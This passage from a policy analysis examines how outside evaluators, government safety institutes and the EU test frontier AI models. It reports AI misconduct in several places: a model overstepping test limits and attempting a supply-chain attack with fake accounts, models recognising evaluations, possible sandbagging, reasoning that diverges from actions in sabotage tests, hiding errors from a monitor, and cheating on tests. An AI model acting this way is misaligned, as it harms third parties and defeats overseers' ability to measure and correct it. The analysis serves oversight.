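A published scoring system would make it easier to check a developer's claim that the evaluator it chose was qualified, or that no qualified evaluator was available.

### What evaluators receive and who decides

External evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and other resources, under the same standard that applies to the developer's own testing teams. Where appropriate, their access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer may run background checks on anyone who could access the model's weights.

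The developer must not store or analyse the tests' inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise it could train the model to refuse those questions, and the next test would understate what the model can do.

The developer chooses the evaluator and explains the choice in its Model Report. It must also include any available reports from its evaluators, which makes it harder to hire two and mention only the one that reported lower scores. Existing confidentiality agreements can limit what the developer shares, but its separate duty to report all relevant test results should still cover the scores. The developer either describes the access it gave the evaluator or arranges for the evaluator to describe it to the AI Office directly. The second option is better if they disagree about whether the access was adequate.

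An outside evaluator cannot veto a release. Suppose a model scores 38% on its developer's own tests and 55% on an outside team's, and the risk tier starts at 50%. The developer has to consider the higher score and report whether and how it influenced the decision. It could still release the model, arguing that the outside team used unrealistic tools. That argument would be hard to make, because the Code requires tests to match what attackers could achieve, and the outside team has shown what a capable group can get from the model.

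### Free access after release

Measure 3.5 contains a separate duty that starts once the model is on the market. The developer must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards
- the chain of thought of both versions, where available

Similarly safe models are also exempt from the requirement to give independent evaluators access. For other models, the developer can provide access through an online interface, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting everyone download the weights. It must publish its criteria for selecting applicants, and it may set stricter criteria for the version without safeguards.

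This duty is well suited to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a research group that applies a new technique a year after release might find a capability that everyone had missed. The group would need access to the version with the fewest safeguards to do this reliably.

The Code also protects the evaluators. A developer may not take legal or technical action against them for their testing or for publishing what they find, provided that they:

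- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data
- do not deliberately use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

The procedure cannot let the developer block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The developer may not train its models on the tests without permission.

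These protections matter because showing that a model has an ability its developer said it lacked embarrasses the developer and may create legal trouble for it. The developer can still refuse the same evaluator access next time, and it would be hard to prove that this was retaliation.

### Levels of access

The Code does not specify how much access is "adequate". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, proposes three levels of access and matches each to one of the Code's standards. Each level includes both access to the model and information about it.

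| Level | What the tester gets | Standard in the Code | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box" access, to send prompts and read the outputs, with minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box" access to some of the model's internals, with substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | "White-box" access to all internals, including the ability to fine-tune, with comprehensive information | More innovative methods | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

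Evaluators miss fewer capabilities when they have more access to a model. Some black-box testers can read the model's chain of thought, which helps them tell whether it refused, underperformed or reached its limit. Access to the model's internal activity helps testers attack it more effectively than they could with prompts alone, and fine-tuning may bring out an ability that prompting does not.

Log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible word, help testers detect answers that the model rarely gives. If a model picks the right answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question 2% of the time, a tester who collects 20 independent answers has a 67% chance of never seeing it, whereas the log-probabilities show the 2% directly.

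Seeing the company's own results also helps testers, because they can then test what the company didn't. Time lets them fix bugs and repeat runs, but they often get little of it. According to the paper, Apollo Research (an organisation that tests AI models) and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, compared with the 20 business days the Code suggests.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a dishonest tester could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. The paper argues that companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries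 use.

The match between the levels and the Code is less certain than the table suggests. The paper relies on the Code's definition of "appropriate", but Appendix 3.5 calls for evaluators to have "adequate" access, a term the Code does not define. AL1 also looks too low for a full assessment of a frontier model. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as an example, but a tester with black-box access cannot fine-tune the model. The similarly safe exemption often already covers the models for which AL1 might be enough.

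### A review of Google DeepMind's inability claim

Outsiders can also examine a developer's argument without testing the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. This is one of the most explicit inability claims a developer has published.

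Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in all. Their expertise included machine learning, AI governance and the safety of engineered systems. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

DeepMind's argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
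2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth or lacks the awareness.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. The second is fairly robust, because DeepMind could be wrong about one of the abilities and still be right overall. The first has no such margin for error, because if a model can cause severe harm without one of these abilities, showing that Gemini lacks that ability does not show that it is safe.

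The reviewers therefore looked for cases of severe harm that involved no stealth, and offered two. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change reached a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

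The CrowdStrike case is better than the Knight Capital case. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which starts at $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold.

Both cases were also accidents, and DeepMind could reasonably reply that a scheming model would have to cause such a failure on purpose without anyone noticing its intent. But a model that needs to get only one harmful change approved may not need to be exceptionally good at deception. The cases show that DeepMind needed to argue for its first branch in more detail, though they don't prove that Gemini could cause such a failure deliberately without its intent being noticed.

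DeepMind had described its support for the claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees. The reviewers also doubted that comparison, since AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. The people checking the work may also grow tired of alerts or trust the system too much.

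For the second branch, the reviewers asked whether each set of test results was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the stronger claim that it would lack such stealth when deployed. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. The support was limited partly because the awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped, and nothing ruled out sandbagging.

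### What the reviewers could not find out

The published case left out a lot that the reviewers needed:

- whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research
- whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and other software around it
- who would use it, since "internal deployment" could mean one research team or Google's roughly 185,000 employees
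- what human oversight there would be in practice
- how long the claim would remain valid, and what behaviour would show that it no longer held
- how DeepMind had analysed the routes to harm, and why it accepted the weaknesses it had identified in its own argument

How long the claim would last is particularly important, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful. DeepMind would therefore be trying to improve some of the abilities that the argument depends on the model lacking.

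The review found serious weaknesses in the argument, but it is not evidence that Gemini can scheme. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they applied the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether the case had supported one. Some of the gaps may exist only in the published version. DeepMind might have had a full, unpublished analysis of routes to harm, and someone working from public documents can't know whether it did.

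Working this way also wasted effort, because the reviewers had to build their own models of the system and the routes to harm, which DeepMind had not published. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A single round of review took four person-months, which is hard to fit into a release schedule.

The review was possible only because DeepMind had published its argument and tests. A three-sentence transparency report would have given the reviewers almost nothing to criticise. They praised DeepMind for publishing, called its argument unusually explicit, and attributed the shortcomings to the state of the field. They also worried that public criticism might discourage other companies from publishing.

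### METR's reviews with company cooperation

Barrett and colleagues name METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as the work most similar to their own. These include a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The main difference is that METR had much more help from Anthropic.

When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave it access to redacted passages and other internal material and answered its questions. The DeepMind reviewers could have settled several items on their list by getting answers to a few questions, such as who would use Gemini and with what tools.

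The drawback of this cooperation is that readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see. The additional material also came from Anthropic, so METR can use it to check whether the company's conclusion follows from what the company knows, but not whether its tests missed an ability. Finding that out requires testing the model, as METR did for Mythos 5.1.

Companies can also stop cooperating. The Code requires signatories to give their external evaluators access, but it gives no comparable right to reviewers of their written arguments.

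### Evaluators, reviewers and auditors

The invented hacking test with 29 spoiled attempts out of 40 shows how much depends on which kind of outsider a company hires.

| | Evaluator | Reviewer of the argument | Compliance auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | The model | The developer's reasoning and evidence | Records of what the developer did |
| Could discover | The model solves 60% of the tasks when it gets a fair chance | A score based on so few fair attempts cannot support the conclusion | The developer promised ten attempts at each task and allowed one |
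| Could miss | An ability that its own methods fail to draw out | An ability that the developer's tests failed to draw out | A poor test that the developer's own rules permit |

*Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. A compliance auditor does none of these things for a finding about a model's capabilities unless the rules it audits against cover test quality.

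However, the job title does not reliably indicate what the work involves. Some proposals use "auditing" to mean a much deeper review, in which outsiders use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims. What an auditor can find depends on its instructions and access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and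 police yourselves."

On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Stan lists SpaceX instead of xAI among the companies.

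As of early December, there is no known public statement on whether these auditors will examine capability findings. The White House's phrase "monitor model safety" could include checking a conclusion that a model is below a threshold. But the accord's emphasis on controls and boards resembles a corporate audit, in which auditors would more likely check whether the company followed its approval process. An auditor could then confirm that the right executive approved a capability assessment without checking whether the assessment was sound.

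The companies will hire their auditors before the control standards are due, so at first the auditors may have no common standard to apply. Each company could then define the work in its own contract, and the six audits might differ in what they cover.

A company could make the commitment firmer on its own. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer that promised in its framework to have an outside auditor examine the evidence for every conclusion that a model falls below a capability threshold would have to allow the audit. Without such a promise, the accord creates no legal duty to have anyone examine that evidence.

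### Evaluators inside the company

The AI Office is considering a much closer form of scrutiny called "embedded evaluation", in which qualified outsiders get "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announces an online workshop on the approach in January 2027.

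An embedded evaluator could notice things a visiting tester would probably miss, such as a test that the company stopped running after an unexpected score. The access under discussion includes models that the company uses only internally, deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, an embedded evaluator at OpenAI who learned that agents were reaching the internet could have questioned whether the test environment was sealed, though the company might not have listened.

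Working alongside a company's staff for months could also make evaluators less independent. They might adopt their colleagues' assumptions or hope for a job there. The AI Office plans to ask whether evaluators should rotate, and whether they need cooling-off periods. It also asks:

- who should grade embedded evaluators, and whether the office itself could do it
- how to take account of an evaluator's earlier work if confidentiality agreements keep it secret
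- whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term
- how to settle disputes when an evaluator wants to widen the scope of the assessment
- when a company may delay or redact a report, and whether the report must explain how the redactions affect its conclusions

Anthropic's February risk report omits even the title of one appendix. An outside reviewer could have helped readers, without revealing the redacted material, by stating that the redaction did not affect the report's conclusion.

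The Code does not expressly require embedded evaluation. The workshop will not change that directly, but it could influence what the AI Office expects. The Code's testing standard rises with the state of the art, so if the office came to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for some risks, a developer would find it harder to defend a week of black-box testing as adequate.

The evaluators in these plans would be independent of both the government and the developer. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has instead proposed that the EU place its own safety teams inside frontier labs.

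## Government safety institute tests before release

The British and American governments run teams that test frontier models, often before public release. Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. CAISI, the American institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Government testers do not rely on developers for income, and some of them know secrets about weapons that private evaluators do not, but they still need developers to give them access to unreleased models.

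### The agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover joint research and testing before and after release. NIST expects them to support "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no duty to submit a particular model, wait for the result or act on it. UK AISI also relies on developers' cooperation.

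In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a second American route, a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily.

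The administration finalised the details of its voluntary tests in August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell what it means for a model to fall below the NSA's standard. If a developer truthfully announced that its model was not "covered", readers would not know whether the model fell just below the standard or far below it.

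President Trump's AI task force, created in October, said on the 9th of that month that developers must also report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). There is no known public sign that the task force has changed CAISI's agreements or given the institute new powers.

### From access to publication

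The developer decides which model to share for testing, and when. Anthropic said that by September 2025 it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations the public never sees, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Early access gives the developer time to fix problems, but the developer may also train the model further after the institute tests it, which makes a low score weaker evidence about the released model.

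The institute needs a version of the model that will attempt dangerous tasks. Developers often reduce or remove safeguards on the models they give CAISI, and UK AISI has tested with the developer's cyber filters switched off.

Government experts can contribute knowledge that a company's staff may not be allowed to have. If a model offers a solution to a problem in nuclear weapon design, the developer may have nobody who can lawfully say whether it would work, but a weapons scientist at a government laboratory could assess it. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the US government who take part in evaluations and give feedback. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

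The developer's release schedule usually limits how long pre-release testing can take. UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and it ran out of time to finish its agent tests of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The 30 days in the executive order would be much closer to the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests.

Losing testing time weakens negative results the most. A team with time for only two independent attempts has about an even chance of missing an attack that the model completes 30% of the time. A rushed test can therefore appear to support a claim that the model lacks a capability when a longer test would refute it.

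The institute reports back to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards before release. Anthropic has changed its defences in response to government findings, according to Ticong. The public may learn much less, although UK AISI publishes accounts of some tests. In its May announcement, NIST said how many evaluations CAISI had done, including tests of models that remain unreleased, but gave no results from them. For many models, the main public account of a government test is the developer's own summary in a system card.

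### OpenAI's o1 in 2024

The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024 and published their findings that month. Of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best other model in the comparison solved 35%. It solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had solved.

OpenAI rated o1 as "Low" for cybersecurity, the bottom level of its policy at the time. The joint test found that o1 was still ahead of its rivals on some hacking tasks, which added detail to the rating without contradicting it. But the institutes did not test o1 against OpenAI's threshold. They also warned that their time and resources were limited, so their scores could not establish the upper limit of o1's abilities.

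### Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview instead checked a claim that the model had dangerous capabilities. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and considered it too powerful for general release, largely because of its hacking ability. A sceptic could have dismissed this assessment as marketing.

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it has to carry out a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. An attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control,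 which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model. The results included the first completion of a second range, "Cooling Tower" (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

| Model | "The Last Ones": average steps out of 32 | "The Last Ones": full completions | "Cooling Tower": full completions |
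|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not reported here | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

These results support Anthropic's claim that the model's hacking ability had jumped. AISI called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models". Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed all the public evidence and also found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

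The increase from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time if each made ten attempts. The three completions of "Cooling Tower" are stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

The step counts are useful for judging inability claims because they show partial progress that a pass-or-fail score leaves out. In February 2026, a developer could truthfully have said that Opus 4.6 had never completed "The Last Ones", but the model got through half the steps on average, and its successor finished the attack two months later.

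UK AISI has also used its tests to estimate how quickly AI models' hacking ability is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. UK AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

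Such estimates could help a developer set a safety margin. Suppose the developer's threshold is a hacking task that takes an expert eight hours, and its best model can reliably complete four-hour tasks. Its models would reach the threshold in about eight months at the November estimate, or in less than five at the February estimate.

### Mythos 5 and the open internet

UK AISI ran another set of cyber tests between 25 and 28 July 2026. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that seven models made 122 attempts on two ranges. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off.

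In ten of the attempts, models took a total of 19 actions beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 attempts, or 21%. The other six models together therefore overstepped in one of their 79 attempts.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) calls this an attempted supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other systems depend on. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

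The attack's failure is weak evidence that Mythos 5 could not carry one out, because it was a single attempt and a different maintainer might have accepted the code. The incident is better evidence of what the model would do with its safeguards off. The UK test therefore gave outsiders a clearer picture of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low in September. The test did not contradict any of Anthropic's conclusions that a model was below a capability threshold.

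UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, and it has improved its isolation and monitoring. These changes were plainly necessary, but restricting internet access may make the tests less realistic. Real attackers can look up documentation and download tools during a break-in, and a model that can't might score lower. The institute could reduce the problem by copying useful websites and tools into the sealed environment. Otherwise, a developer could not safely assume that a low score in the new environment meant the same as a low score in the old one.

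AISI has also found models cheating in its cyber capability tests, so even a high score needs checking before anyone treats it as a measure of skill.

### DeepSeek, without the developer's consent

CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, a later version of R1, and V3.1. It ran them on its own servers and compared them with four American models across 19 benchmarks.

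The best American model outperformed V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

DeepSeek is not known to have published a conclusion that any of these models fell below a dangerous-capability threshold, so CAISI had no such claim to support or contradict. Its evaluation provided evidence DeepSeek had not provided. The results suggest that the DeepSeek models were less capable at hacking than the best American models but complied more readily with harmful requests. The jailbreak figures matter less than they would for a closed model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

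One caveat is that CAISI, an American agency, was comparing American products with those of a foreign competitor. Its access also had advantages, because DeepSeek could not choose the version, shorten the test or ask for changes to the report. But this approach works only after release, when it is too late to stop people from obtaining an open model.

Once a closed model is on sale, an institute could buy access like any other customer, but it would then usually be testing the safeguards along with the model. The agreements are valuable mainly because they give the institutes earlier access and a version that does not refuse requests.

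### Models that recognise tests

Even a long test on an unrestricted model could mislead if the model behaved differently because it knew it was being tested. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, such as whether it obeys limits when nobody seems to be watching.

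The 96% figure counts cases in which the model considered the possibility. It does not show that the model was sure, or that it behaved any differently as a result.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators looked at signals inside the model during an automated audit. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, a judging model linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the system card gives little information about how, or how much, the awareness changed behaviour. Readers need that information most, because a model that becomes slightly more polite in a test is much less worrying than one that hides an intention to sabotage.

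Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They also examined, separately, whether a model tends to treat a scenario as a test and whether it can tell tests from real use. In later work that included Mythos Preview, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the two apart when asked, which it acknowledges could undermine its results.

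A model that recognises an alignment test can pass it simply by behaving well while it detects that it is being observed, which directly undermines the test. Capability tests are less exposed to this problem, because a model can recognise an obvious exercise, such as a capture-the-flag challenge, and still perform at its full ability. A high score remains good evidence of ability as long as the model did not cheat.

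A model's ability to recognize tests would undermine a low score only if the model also had a tendency to underperform and could do so without the testers noticing. OpenAI's tests of Astra provide evidence on the last point, since Astra could hide deliberate errors from a monitor when told to. No known public evidence shows that Mythos 5.2 underperformed in capability tests. The 96% finding therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 is below its threshold for novel weapons, but it means a developer can no longer argue that its model would not know when to hold back.

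UK AISI reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In its sabotage tests, Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of the cases where it carried on with sabotage it had already reasoned about, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The mismatches include cases where a model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. UK AISI does not know why the mismatches happened. A tester who saw only the finished work could easily miss them, which is a good reason to insist on access to the reasoning.

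Testers could measure whether a model scores differently when it knows it is being tested. They might give it 500 hacking tasks labelled as a test and 500 equally difficult ones that look like routine work for a security company. If the model solved 12% of each, knowing about the test probably would not matter. If it solved 12% of the labelled tasks and 30% of the others, the test score would badly understate its ability. The comparison would fail if the model realised that the routine-looking tasks were also a test, so testers would also want to try fine-tuning it to perform at its best.

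### Access withdrawn and restored

The voluntary system came under strain in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them.

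A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's earlier access. Ticong points out that UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5, even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations after a US government review.

Anthropic withheld the next model after Mythos 5 because of an order from the White House, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, though accounts differ on whether it was an order or a request. There is no public evidence that Anthropic was retaliating for UK AISI's report on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, although the report had come out about a month earlier, on 4 August.

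The White House reversed its position in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. UK AISI evidently regained access, because it tested Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November.

Before Mythos 5.1 was released, UK AISI could have given a second opinion on Anthropic's uncertain CB-2 judgment while there was still time to change the release. Anthropic reported that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though it cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI, which had found the original problem, had no chance to check this improvement before launch.

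The episode also showed that a company willing to cooperate with UK AISI may still withhold a model because its own government asks it to. No agreement between UK AISI and a developer could prevent this, and Britain had no legal means of requiring access.

### Limits on what the institutes can do with a result

Neither institute can stop or delay a release. If UK AISI finds that a model can complete an attack that its developer said it could not, the institute can tell the developer, but under the voluntary arrangements the developer may still release the model. The developer may have binding duties elsewhere to take the finding seriously. The EU Code, for example, requires signatories to report all relevant test results to the AI Office.

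An institute could put pressure on a developer by publishing its findings, but neither institute is known to have a statutory right to publish what it learns from confidential access. Its disclosures depend largely on the terms it agreed with the developer. The developer can therefore have the greatest influence over the public account of the test that most threatens its claim. It could report that the institute "tested the model for cyber risks" without adding that the testers ran out of time, or that they got a higher score from the model than the developer did.

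OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI could not finish its tests of Astra, but readers cannot tell how often other companies leave out such details. A short statement from the institute would help, even if the results had to stay secret. Without revealing anything useful to an attacker, it could give the version tested, the time allowed and the areas covered, and say whether the developer's summary is accurate.

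The classified American assessment needs an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same NSA director writes the standard and applies it, with no outside experts able to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers for money. The proposal would take extra time and the public still would not see the results, but someone outside the NSA would at least have a chance to notice a bad test.

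### The case for voluntary testing

A good argument for voluntary testing is that it encourages candour. Anthropic, for example, gave government researchers early versions of its safeguards, data from its filters and internal security information, and let them look for ways round the safeguards. A company dealing with a regulator might leave the discussions to its lawyers, disclose only what the law required and dispute any further requests. Engineers are more likely to admit they are unsure about a result if doing so can't lead to a fine.

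This argument is stronger when the aim is to improve a model before release than when it is to contest the developer's claims about it. An institute that relies on a developer's goodwill for its next test has reason to be cautious about publicly contradicting that developer. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. To its credit, UK AISI's report on Mythos 5 shows that the institute will publish uncomfortable findings, including about its own test security, but a system of checks should not have to depend on an institute's willingness to do so.

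The argument about classified knowledge also applies to mandatory testing, because government scientists would know the same secrets if the law required developers to provide their models. A law could also keep the present cooperation and give the institute a right of access only when a developer refused. The European Commission already has a power of this kind, which the British and American institutes lack.

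The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists weaknesses in British policy that include the lack of statutory powers for model access, of independent verification of safety claims, and of a power to stop dangerous activity. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. The amendments that Narayan was preparing in October concern the reporting of AI-related security breaches by operators of critical infrastructure and would not give UK AISI a right to test models.

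As of early December 2026, neither UK AISI nor CAISI is known to have gained statutory powers to demand a model, delay its release or overrule a developer's conclusion.

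## How the European Commission can contest a developer's finding

Of the public bodies described so far, only the European Commission can demand access to a model, test it and order its developer to withdraw it. The AI Office has exercised these powers on the Commission's behalf since 2 August 2026. They range from asking questions to imposing fines, and each has its own conditions.

| Step | What the Commission needs first | What the developer must do |
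|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | A stated purpose; anything beyond the existing documentation must be necessary to assess compliance | Supply it correctly and completely |
| Evaluate a model to check compliance (Article 92) | Insufficient information from earlier requests; consultation of the AI Board | Give access |
| Evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk (Article 92) | A model in the systemic risk category; consultation of the AI Board | Give access |
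| Require mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Reduce the risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | A reason why this is "necessary and appropriate" | Comply |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | A finding that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, after giving it a hearing | Pay, or challenge the fine in court |

The AI Board represents the EU's member states. The Commission has to consult it before an evaluation but does not need its agreement.

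### How a doubt reaches the Commission

The AI Office may doubt a finding when it reads the Model Report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, the office can take any action it needs to monitor compliance, including checking whether signatories are following the Code.

Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Their complaints can concern Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. Mätzler reports that the Commission's AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool. An employee might know that the developer stopped a test after an unfavorable score, while downstream companies can usually describe only what the released model did.

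The Act's Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic risk category. It must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it does not have to test the model first. If it lacks evidence, it can ask the Commission to request information from the developer.

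At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). On a panel of 60, that means at least 31 experts, most of whom work at universities, which makes alerts slow to issue. The Commission would find it hard to ignore an alert with that much support, but it is not obliged to act on one.

### From documents to the model

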